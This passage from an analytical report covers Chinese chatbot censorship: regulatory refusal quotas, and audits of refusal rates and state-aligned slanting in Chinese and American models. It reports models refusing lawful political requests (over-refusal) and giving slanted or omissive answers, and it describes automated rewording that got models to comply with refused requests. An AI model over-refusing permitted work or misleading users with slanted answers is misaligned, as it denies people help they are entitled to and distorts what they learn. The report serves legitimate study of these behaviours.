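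Writing about a collective-action event made censorship 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, depending on the event. Criticising the government made no clear difference. Two-thirds of the sites used the review stage, which caught 40 per cent of all the posts, most of which never appeared. It seems to have worked by matching keywords, and if anything it held back slightly more posts that supported the government. Posts praising the new corruption policy, for example, used the word "corruption" more often than posts criticising it. The people who read posts afterwards were mainly responsible for singling out collective action.

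The team also tested posts about events just outside the definition. Posts about that year's big march in Hong Kong, or about a protest that had spread mainly as an internet meme, were not clearly more likely to be removed than posts about ordinary policy. The censors seem to have been concerned mainly with crowds on the mainland rather than with protest as a subject.

*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this account with the view that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Comparing posts for and against the government can't fully settle which view is right, because a protest may embarrass the government whatever people write about it, and censors might delete even supportive posts to keep the protest quiet. Better evidence comes from events that embarrassed nobody in power, such as the rush to buy salt and the online support for Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner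 whom the central government also supported. Censors still removed the posts backing Chen from a local website, probably because Chen had a record of organising people.

These priorities also make more sense as a way to hide information than to intimidate critics. If the government wanted deletions to frighten its critics, it would be strange to delete its supporters' posts just as often and leave so much abuse online. To stop people from hearing that a crowd was forming, however, it would have to remove every mention, including friendly ones. The posts date from 2011 and 2013, and the censors' priorities may have changed since then. Finding out whether chatbots draw the line in the same place requires auditing their answers.

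### Arrests in Saudi Arabia

Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, studied what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known people for what they had written online. They used more than 300 million tweets and Google search data from 2010 to 2017.

Prison deterred the Saudis who were jailed, and they dissented less online afterwards. But their followers on Twitter dissented more, and some criticised the royal family or called for a change of regime. Searches for the prisoners' names increased, and other prominent Saudis behaved much as before. The reaction resembles the rise in support for critics on Weibo after China arrested them on openly political charges. Both are poor guides to what the wider public thinks.

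Repression appeared to work on the prisoners but backfire among their followers, so a study of either group alone would have been misleading. Both effects should be much weaker when a chatbot refuses a request, because the user suffers nothing comparable to prison and no followers are watching.

### Can a chatbot cause the same shock?

The Instagram block backfired because people had lost something they used every day and could get it back by installing an app. Users of a Chinese chatbot that has never answered questions about Tiananmen have not lost anything and, like the students before the quizzes, may have little idea how much they would value a full answer. A refusal also denies them only that one answer, since the chatbot will still help with their homework. China blocked ChatGPT within three months of its release, probably before many people there had come to depend on it.

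Low demand helps the regime less with chatbots than it did with foreign news, though. Most of Chen and Yang's students never tried to visit a blocked news site, so they never had to decide how much they wanted to read one. Someone whose question is refused already has at least some interest in the answer. A user with a VPN and a foreign chatbot can ask it the same question within seconds, and may do this routinely after a few refusals. Only a minority can do this, since a refusal sends users to an alternative only if they know about it and can reach it. A user without a VPN is more likely to give up or accept whatever a Chinese search engine offers.

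Censorship of chatbots could still cause a shock, for example if a developer tightened the rules on a model that used to answer freely and regular users lost something they relied on. An answer that disappears halfway through might have a little of the same effect, because the user has seen that it existed.

An emergency seems more dangerous for the regime. Suppose the chemical plant in the earlier example catches fire, and within an hour ten thousand residents ask a chatbot whether the smoke is poisonous. If it refuses to answer, they all learn at about the same time that it won't help with a question they can't put off or forget by watching a video. Many would start looking for another source, as people did after Tianjin. Fewer would look if the chatbot falsely assured them that the air was safe, at least until they developed symptoms.

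## What China's rules require of AI providers

King and colleagues had to infer the censors' priorities from the posts that disappeared. For chatbots, Chinese regulators have published some of these priorities in rules for providers, which include pass marks for a test of refusals. The rules show what officials want chatbots to refuse and, more surprisingly, what they want them to answer.

### Bans and approvals

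The main legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven Chinese central government agencies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, issued it in July 2023, and it took effect that August. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that companies or universities use only internally.

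Under Article 4, providers and users must uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of national virtues. Banned content includes incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, false information, and anything that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A strict official could apply these words to most criticism of the government. But King and colleagues found that censors left much criticism online, so the wording is probably a poor guide to what providers have to withhold in practice.

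Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible for content as its producer, much as a publisher is responsible for what it prints. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Users may well notice a removal, but retraining can leave no visible sign, so the same restriction could start out overt and become covert.

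Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This criterion resembles collective-action potential, but it applies to a whole service rather than a single text or request. A chatbot that anyone can use to draft a petition would presumably qualify.

### Turning the bans into tests

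*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, turns bans on things engineers can't measure directly, such as harm to the nation's image, into tests that a company can run. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight are violations of the Core Socialist Values, nine are forms of discrimination, and the other 14 cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information.

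Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The main figures are the same in both texts.

Each provider needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and should update it weekly. It also needs three banks of test questions:

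| Questions in the bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The permitted questions must cover China's system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that refuses whenever Chinese politics comes up will fail.

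The pass marks are less binding than they look. The 2025 standard puts the refusal percentages in an appendix "for reference", although its main text contains the 90 per cent requirement and the basic rule that a model must refuse extreme questions and answer all others. A catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes the standard as recommended. But TC260 links the tests to filing, for which a provider submits an assessment report, so a company that wants approval has good reason to pass them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in the introduction to its translation of the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures when competition is fierce and models change fast.

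### A provider that refuses too often

Suppose a provider draws 300 questions from each refusal bank. Its chatbot refuses 288 (96 per cent) of the forbidden questions, which is above the minimum of 285. But it also refuses 21 (7 per cent) of the permitted questions, which is above the maximum of 15. Under the 2025 method, a provider has to meet every criterion for model output, so this one fails. To pass, it must get the chatbot to answer at least six more of the permitted questions.

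A careful company would aim well below the cap, because the result depends partly on which questions end up in the sample. A chatbot that refuses 5 per cent of permitted questions in the long run would refuse more than 15 in over four out of ten random samples of 300. At a long-run rate of 3 per cent, this would happen in only about one sample in fifty.

The minimum for forbidden questions is looser on politics than it seems. Of the 17 risks that this bank must cover, only three are plainly political: subversion, threats to national security or image, and separatism or instability. At the minimum of 20 questions per risk, a bank of 500 needs only 60 questions on these subjects, and a sample of 300 would contain about 36. A chatbot that refused everything else could answer 15 of those and still pass. (It would be a reckless way to run a company, given Article 14.)

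### What the cap rewards

The failing provider now needs its chatbot to answer six questions it used to refuse. Suppose one is about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. A full account might count as harming the nation's image, and a refusal counts towards the cap. A short answer about hardship and bad weather avoids both problems. The test on permitted questions measures only whether the chatbot refused, and the other content test checks for banned material, not missing facts. The accuracy rule offers limited protection against such omissions because it requires conformity with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception".

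A provider can comply with the cap on refusals by answering fully rather than distorting its answers, and on most questions about geography or customs it has no reason not to. But when a company is unsure how much it may say, leaving out information is safer than refusing or answering fully. The cap also limits how far a provider can hide political refusals among harmless ones.

For forbidden questions, by contrast, companies have an incentive to refuse outright, because an evasive answer might not count as a refusal. But neither text defines "refusal", so a deflection might count as a refusal in one test and as an answer in the other. Under the 2024 document, the company may do the assessment itself.

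The tests also encourage companies to censor the model itself as well as the software around it. Both texts define model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, and at least 90 per cent of that output must be free of the listed risks. A company therefore has to train the model to produce acceptable responses, which may be refusals or slanted answers, because a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards can't meet this requirement.

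The 2024 document contains the clearest official request for a slant. It required providers to check users' input in order to guide the model towards "positive" content, and barred companies from training on information that China blocks. The 2025 standard contains neither clause. Officials may have become less interested in steering answers, or they may simply have thought other clauses were sufficient, such as the ban on any data source with more than 5 per cent "illegal and unhealthy" information.

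### Filings and campaigns

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Local regulators had registered another 955 applications that run on models already on file. These totals count only successes, so they don't show how many applicants failed, gave up or made their chatbots more cautious to pass.

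The regulator also runs heavily publicized campaigns called "Clear and Bright". One against AI misuse began in April 2025. In its first phase, officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and nearly 3,700 accounts, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) describes the main targets as face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels on AI content. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) adds that Shanghai officials also pursued unregistered AI services and apps that undress people in photos. The 3,500 cases should therefore not all be counted as political censorship.

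The 2026 campaign focused more directly on how companies control their models. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) announced a four-month campaign that would include checks on models' registration and safety reviews. Officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which lists missing filings and weak filtering among the main targets. They also removed nine open-source datasets. A machine-written summary, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), gives totals of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, probably for the second phase.

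In April, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) wrote in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that new measures on services that imitate human interaction had largely completed China's system of AI regulation. The measures took effect in July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), which also reports that the state planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law.

### A display for companies

The kind of display Huang describes works better on companies than on users, because a provider's lawyers read the regulator's announcements and know who issued them. The announcements are also public, so each company knows that its competitors have seen them. That makes obeying easier, because a company has less reason to fear losing customers to a rival whose AI answers more freely.

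The July statement that Xinhua carried praises five companies for their work in the campaign. Huawei added a check on AI filings to its app store, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu built a review model to catch users whose intentions change over a long conversation. The statement also credits MiniMax and DeepSeek with blocking malware requests and screening training data. This shows small developers that even the industry's biggest companies go along with the regulator.

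The regulator also publicises punishments. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes ten recent cases, two involving AI services that had skipped the security assessment. One was a Sichuan company's mini-program that offered chat and image generation without the required labels, and the regulator had it taken offline. The other was a pair of websites, run by a Jiangsu company, that relayed users' questions to several companies' models. The company received a warning and an order to correct the problem and deal strictly with the people responsible. Relays matter to a censor because they may bypass a provider's own filter, as one did in the tests of Kimi.

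The offence in both cases was running an unassessed service that posed a risk, with no mention of a harmful answer. The announcement withholds the companies' names, so it can't do much to shame them publicly, but other companies can learn the offence, the law and the penalty from it. The order about responsible people should worry managers in particular, since the 2024 document requires senior staff to sign any in-house assessment.

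Users see much less of this. If an app never passes Huawei's check, they won't know it is missing from the store. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires live apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so users can tell from this that a service has official clearance, but not what the model withholds.

This evidence does not directly show that the publicity made companies more cautious. The totals come from a regulator that benefits from looking busy. Companies could also conclude that many developers thought they could ignore the rules, if officials found 14,000 offending products nearly three years after the rules took effect. The penalties in the two AI cases were also fairly mild. A large company has more to lose, because Article 21 allows officials to suspend its service if it refuses to make corrections.

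### What users must be told

Neither the Interim Measures nor either version of the standard requires a provider to tell users why it has withheld an answer. Providers must offer a way to complain and disclose the "limitations of the service", but a general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes might satisfy the disclosure requirement.

The standards' rules on repeat offenders come closer to open intimidation. Under the 2024 document, three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row, or five in a day, should lead to measures such as suspension. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the number but obliges them to announce the rule to users. This meets only half of Roberts's condition for fear. Users learn the punishment, which is much milder than prison, but "illegal or unhealthy" is too vague for them to know what counts as an offence.

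Article 14 contains a more serious threat. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must keep the records and report to the authorities. A refusal that mentioned this duty would resemble Karpa's reminder of surveillance. Companies could easily add such a sentence, but the three texts don't require it, which is some evidence that officials don't rely on refusals to frighten ordinary users.

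It is weak evidence, though, because the drafters may have left the wording of refusals to companies. The purpose of the 5 per cent cap is just as hard to establish. Officials may want chatbots to spread a flattering account of China, which would explain why the permitted questions include ones about its image and its martyrs. They may equally want Chinese products to be useful enough to compete, since Article 3 gives development and security equal emphasis. Published rules also leave out anything officials tell companies in private.

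The question banks would show how each company sorts questions. For example, a company has to decide whether a question about petitioning against a chemical plant is a threat to social stability, which the chatbot must refuse, or an ordinary question about China's system, which it must answer. The three texts don't require companies to publish these decisions.

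## Audits of what state-aligned models answer

Chinese companies keep their lists of forbidden questions private, but anyone can ask their models sensitive questions and examine the replies. Researchers do this systematically in audits, giving several models the same prompts and classifying the answers. In most audits, they group models by the developer's country. A model is state-aligned if its political answers reflect a state's rules, pressure or media. The developer's country alone doesn't establish this, so researchers also have to rule out other reasons for any difference. Audits don't involve observing users, but they can show roughly how much of the censorship a user could notice.

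### Refusals and wrong answers

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, most from 2023 and two from 2025. Nearly all of the 145 prompts begin with "Please tell me about...". Some concern events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, and others come from Human Rights Watch reports or from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Pan and Xu set out to give every model each prompt in 100 separate conversations.

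They counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They called a reply completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for instance, had to mention both her profession and her arrest. The table shows the results for prompts in Chinese, averaged over the settings they tried. The last column is calculated from the other two.

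| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Completely inaccurate, as a share of replies that weren't refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 7% |

The other two American models, both versions of Llama 2, refused 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Pan and Xu left them out of the accuracy test because the models sometimes answered Chinese prompts in English.

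Of every 100 replies from DeepSeek, about 36 were open refusals, 22 were completely wrong and 42 contained at least the key facts. This breakdown assumes that the refusal and inaccuracy rates are both shares of all replies, which Pan and Xu don't say outright. Their supplement suggests it, because it gives an inaccuracy rate for all 145 prompts in every model setting, probably including prompts that a model always refused. The breakdown also assumes that refusals weren't counted as inaccurate. They can't generally have been, since BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time and was completely inaccurate only 8 per cent of the time.

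By this count, overt censorship is much more common than covert censorship. The gap widens after allowing for ordinary mistakes, since the GPT models, which have no Chinese regulator to satisfy, were completely wrong in 7 to 10 per cent of their replies. A similar error rate would leave perhaps 12 to 15 of DeepSeek's 22 wrong replies unexplained by ordinary mistakes.

But the accuracy test is lenient. An answer that mentioned Gao Yu's arrest but called it deserved would pass. The length of the answers suggests that more was missing. When DeepSeek didn't refuse, its answers averaged about 590 characters on the less sensitive topics but about 405 across all topics, nearly a third less. GPT-4o's answers were about 12 per cent shorter by the same comparison. Short answers aren't necessarily censored, but the true covert share could easily be larger than 22 per cent.

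BaiChuan's apparent accuracy, which is about the same as GPT-4's, also overstates how well it did. It answered only two in five questions, and about a fifth of those answers were completely wrong.

Pan and Xu don't report how many of the wrong answers disputed the premise, left out the main point or invented facts. They argue that chatbots make suppression less obvious than deletion or blocking does, because the user nearly always gets a reply, such as an apology, an excuse or a false statement. This seems right for the wrong answers but is less convincing for the refusals, which users can plainly see.

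### Is it the regulation?

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese models refuse more because regulation requires it, and they checked two other explanations. One is that Chinese training text differs from the text that American companies use. If that alone explained the gap, refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question. The Chinese models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

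Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, such as Deng Xiaoping, the 1911 Revolution and China's charity law, to test whether weaker technology or different customers could explain the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on these topics, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were simply worse.

This second check doesn't rule out gaps in the training text, because decades of deletion would have left the widest gaps on the sensitive topics. A model with such a gap might output "I don't know", which was on Pan and Xu's list of refusal keywords.

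ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the Interim Measures, refused least. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their comparison can't establish a cause.

### The same petition in two countries

Liu and colleagues devised a test for political sensitivity that doesn't require comparing one company's model with another's. They wrote requests about 18 policies, such as a minimum wage or rules on campus speech, and varied the setting (China, a foreign democracy or invented towns), the kind of help requested (organising other people, or only a piece of writing by one person) and the position taken (for or against the government's policy). This made 216 political requests, all peaceful and lawful. The Chinese and foreign versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

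In English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China and 24.0 per cent of those set abroad. The rate for invented towns was 28.5 per cent, so the mere mention of a place didn't explain the high rate for China. Doubao refused often in every setting, including 61 per cent of the requests set abroad. The other three refused 11 to 13 per cent of the requests set abroad and 71 to 90 per cent of those set in China.

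Averaged over all the settings, the same models refused 59.7 per cent of requests for help with organising and 32.6 per cent of requests for help with solitary writing. They also refused requests that supported the government, including 53.7 per cent of those to organise people in favour of a policy, but only 23.6 per cent of those to write in favour of it. Opposing the government raised the refusal rate by 15 percentage points, and organising raised it by 27.

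King and colleagues found a similar pattern on social media, where censors removed posts about crowds regardless of which side the posts took. The newcomer who wants to fight the chemical plant could probably get a model to write an angry letter more easily than a plan to collect signatures.

However, the effect varied widely between models. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but made no difference for DeepSeek (−2 points). Liu and colleagues also tested harmless community activities and found that organising raised refusals by 8 points even there, so a small part of the effect may come from a general tendency to refuse requests that involve organising. The effect was about 19 points larger for political activities. This difference is statistically significant if the topics are treated as the sample, but not after accounting for the small number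 of models (p = 0.26). The result is therefore stronger evidence about these four models than about Chinese models in general.

### Refusing more than the censors delete

Over-refusal means refusing requests that don't pose the danger a rule is meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues found a political version of it. The Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests for help with criticism that involved no organising, whereas human censors left most criticism online.

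The models could generally distinguish solitary criticism from attempts to mobilise people. When Liu and colleagues gave them the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one, three of the four correctly labelled 95 per cent of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone. Yet in the English experiment they had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled this way. Doubao declined to label requests about political organising in China 61 out of 72 times, but almost never declined to label other requests.

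Liu and colleagues can't determine why the models refuse so broadly. A developer may be cautious because giving a forbidden answer could hurt it more than annoying a customer. Training models to refuse other kinds of harmful requests may also have made them refuse political ones, or the models may have learned to refuse this way from their training text.

Broad refusal isn't obviously good for the regime. If a chatbot refuses to help with a complaint, the complaint may never reach officials who could learn from it, although the company still has a record of the request.

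The models also refuse less firmly than their refusal rates suggest. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used software to reword refused requests up to 64 times each. The Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5 per cent of the requests they had refused in English. The American models complied with 40.7 per cent, ranging from 8.3 per cent for Claude to 81.4 per cent for GPT-4o. These results are preliminary and come from requests for help with tasks such as election rigging, not from the petitions. Few people would reword a question 64 times, so for most users a refusal that rewording can overcome is friction of the kind Roberts describes.

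### Softer replies in Chinese

The 86.1 per cent figure measures how often the models withheld help, whether overtly or covertly. Liu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined openly, only pointed to official channels, or answered a different, safer question. Kimi's lecture on expressing opinions in accordance with the law therefore counts as a refusal. The share of refusals that were covert is unknown.

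Liu and colleagues report that when they repeated the experiment in Chinese, deflection made up 23 per cent of political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. Their coding rules count a reply that only redirects the user as a refusal, so the deflections must be mainly replies that gave some of the requested help and hedged on the rest. Many users would probably take such a reply for the chatbot's best effort.

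Refusals rose by about as much in Chinese as in English when a request involved organising. Setting a request in China rather than abroad raised refusals by only 18 points in Chinese, compared with 62 in English. If hedged replies count as failures to help, the 18 rises to 32. The smaller gap in Chinese could mean that the models refuse fewer requests about China or more requests about other places.

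The coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary because two AI systems did it and nobody has resolved their disagreements. When Liu and colleagues resolved the disagreements in the English data, 116 answers moved into the refusal category and 17 moved out of it. If the Chinese data follow the same pattern, some of the hedged answers may be recoded as refusals.

Even so, these models were more evasive in Chinese, which suits a government that prefers its censorship to go unnoticed. A government that wanted refusals to intimidate its own citizens would want them to be bluntest in Chinese.

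Other audits disagree about whether the language of a prompt affects the answer. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but they mostly tested older models and asked for facts, not for help. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, answered almost identically in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. That test was small, and a general impression of similarity could easily miss a chatbot refusing in one language and hedging in another.

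### Fewer refusals, more slant

The best evidence that refusal counts can mislead comes from models that describe pictures. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models, seven of them Chinese, and collected 21,708 replies. Some prompts showed a politically sensitive photograph, such as the one of the man facing the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, and asked for a description. Others named the subject without showing a picture.

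Yang and colleagues coded refusals separately from what they call state-aligned framing, in which the reply promotes the government's account over the documented facts. In one reply, a column of tanks became a "military parade". In another, a detention facility in Xinjiang became a vocational training centre. The four models from Alibaba's Qwen series changed a good deal from one generation to the next:

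| Model | Release | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Refusals fell by roughly half, while slanted replies became nearly seven times as common. Anyone who counted only refusals would have wrongly concluded that censorship had fallen just as much. Titova and colleagues' model of repression predicts this kind of error.

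Keyword searches miss most slanted replies. Yang and colleagues found that a keyword detector caught 73 per cent of refusals but only 4.6 per cent of slanted replies, because a slanted reply, such as a confident description of a parade, may not contain "sorry" or "I cannot". Answer length can also mislead. Pan and Xu treated short answers as a possible sign of censorship, but the typical Qwen answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800 over the four generations.

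Users are likely to meet this problem in ordinary text chats as well. When the prompt named a person or event in words, the nine models refused 25.0 per cent of the time and slanted 36.5 per cent of their replies. When the prompt used a picture of the same subjects, they refused 1.4 per cent of the time and slanted 9.8 per cent of their replies. Some of that difference arises because a model won't censor its reply about a dissident whose face it doesn't recognise.

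Language again affected whether the models refused or slanted their replies. The Chinese models slanted 18.7 per cent of their replies in Chinese and 7.1 per cent in English, but refused slightly less often in Chinese. The two Western models also slanted more replies in Chinese (6.4 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent in English), although no Chinese law required their makers to do so.

The Qwen trend rests on four models, too few to establish it statistically (p = 0.083), and they differ in size and design as well as date. All four are small enough to run on a personal computer, and Yang and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the one that had it. China's cap on refusals would encourage a change like this, but the data don't link the two.

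Slant is also harder to identify than refusal. Two AI systems judged every reply, and three human experts checked 200 of them. The experts agreed only moderately about which replies were slanted. The AI judges missed more than half of the replies that most of the experts considered slanted, so the true rates may be higher. The gap between Chinese and Western models is less certain, because it was about threefold in one AI judge's ratings and 1.6-fold in the other's.

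Slanted answers can also be overt. Among the slanted Qwen replies, the share that openly endorsed the government's position rose from 47 to 75 per cent. Readers who know the official phrases would recognise them at once.

Counting omissions wouldn't reliably measure censorship. Nearly 85 per cent of all replies left out or got wrong at least one expected fact, mostly because the model just described what was in the picture. The Western models did this more often than the Chinese ones, so they would look more heavily censored by that measure.

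### Auditors with something at stake

On 28 September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark that, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), contains 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. An automated grader decides whether each answer is balanced, repeats the official position, avoids the question or refuses it. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for Mistral Small and 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

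Three-tenths of Claude's answers about China were scored as unbalanced, presumably without any influence from Beijing, so an unbalanced answer isn't always a state-aligned one. The balance score also treats a refusal and a page of propaganda as the same failure, although a refusal is much easier to notice. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so most of its censorship was overt. Qwen 3.6 was more covert when asked about censorship in the United States, beginning with a fairly balanced description and ending with a defense of China's way of governing the internet.

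Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, so it benefits if they distrust Chinese models. Its numbers may still be right, and Jarvis AI notes that the company published its method and sample answers for others to check.

Another auditor with similar interests, the company Interpretic AI, measured censorship in one of Alibaba's Qwen models in October 2026 and then released its own version of the model with the censorship removed. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of the company's results.

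Governments and media monitors have also tested Chinese models, often with their own security in mind. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek hid key facts and added Chinese propaganda in answers about Estonian security. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that DeepSeek, when asked whether Chinese technology was safe, gave polished reassurance and didn't mention documented hacking.

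NewsGuard, which monitors false news, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-linked media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. Because that figure combines the two outcomes, it doesn't show how often the models repeated a claim.

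Some Chinese models, however, have criticised their government quite freely. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports on hundreds of questions that the testing company Vals AI put to Chinese, American and other models. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and referred to extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Chinese law applies to all the Chinese developers, so it can't by itself explain why their models differ so much.

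### What a refusal doesn't prove

Liu and colleagues also compared the Chinese models with American ones, but the result was inconclusive. They used 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election or persecuting an ethnic group, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as for help with hacking. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and 100 per cent of the non-political ones, while the American models refused 64.7 and 94.3 per cent. The gap between the Chinese and American models was therefore 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests.

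With only eight models, a gap like that can arise by chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Most of the gap comes from two permissive American models, Gemini, which refused only 21 per cent of the political requests, and GPT-4o, which refused 60 per cent. Without those two, the extra political gap disappears (−0.9 points). GPT-5.5 and Claude refused about as often as the Chinese models.

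Most people would want a chatbot to refuse these requests, which also sets them apart from questions about Tiananmen. A model may refuse to help rig an election because its developer fears the Communist Party or dislikes rigged elections, and the refusal looks the same either way.

American models treated China differently in the petition experiment too, refusing 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in foreign democracies. Judging by the published rates, nearly all these refusals concerned organising. The models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government's policies and a little under a quarter of requests to organise in support of them.

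No Chinese regulator approves these models. Their developers may have taught them to be careful with requests that could get the user arrested, such as help planning a protest in Beijing. The models may also have absorbed from their training text the idea that protest in China is forbidden. A Royal Australian Air Force summary describes research with a similar result, in which leading AI models refused requests for political criticism more often when it concerned countries that restrict speech.

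The Chinese models refuse more often than the American models, especially when the request comes from one person writing alone. They declined 32.6 per cent of such requests, while the American models declined 0.5 per cent. Concern for the user's safety seems unlikely to explain so many refusals, particularly since the Chinese models also declined nearly a quarter of requests to write in support of the government.

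### Separating politics from safety

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political refusals from safety refusals. They assembled the PSP dataset of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, and half from prompts that are sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries. To remove the request but keep the topic, they then reduced each prompt to a simple question asking whether the model could answer questions about that topic.

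A model that refuses to write a leaflet calling for violence in Tibet may be refusing for safety reasons. If it also refuses to say whether it can answer questions about Tibet, the violence can't explain that refusal, and Yadav and colleagues count this as censorship.

Most refusals disappeared in the simpler version. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37 to 7 per cent, and that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 fell from 39 to 5. The DeepSeek model's rate fell from 26 to 12, so nearly half its refusals remained. Yadav and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek actively censors.

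They draw the same conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B, a small American model from Meta. It appears to have the highest refusal rate, at 27 per cent, but this is a share of its usable replies, and 87 per cent of its replies were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up only about 3 per cent of all its replies.

DeepSeek made the tested model by retraining Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B, and whether that training introduced the censorship depends heavily on where one draws the line between a full refusal and a reluctant answer. Full refusals alone suggest that it did, since the original Llama fully refused fewer than 1 per cent of the simple questions. But Llama partly refused another 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's version. If both kinds of refusal count, the two models are nearly level, at 21 per cent for Llama and 18 per cent for DeepSeek's version.

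In another experiment, Yadav and colleagues edited the internal representations of the small Llama model, which is American, to remove the information that separates political prompts from others. Its refusal rate on the original prompts fell from 63 to 15 per cent. Politics seems to have triggered many of those refusals, but a crude safety rule that treats all heated political topics as dangerous would have the same effect even if no state were involved.

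The PSP test also does not measure slant or omission, because it defines censorship as a kind of refusal. A model that answered questions about Tibet by reciting the official history would pass.

Even slanted answers don't prove that a state directed them. Aleph Alpha found the Chinese party line in 17 per cent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. Aleph Alpha blames roughly 3,500 training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million in total. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is correct, Nvidia passed on Chinese censorship without being asked to, and possibly without noticing.

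### Models and narratives from other states

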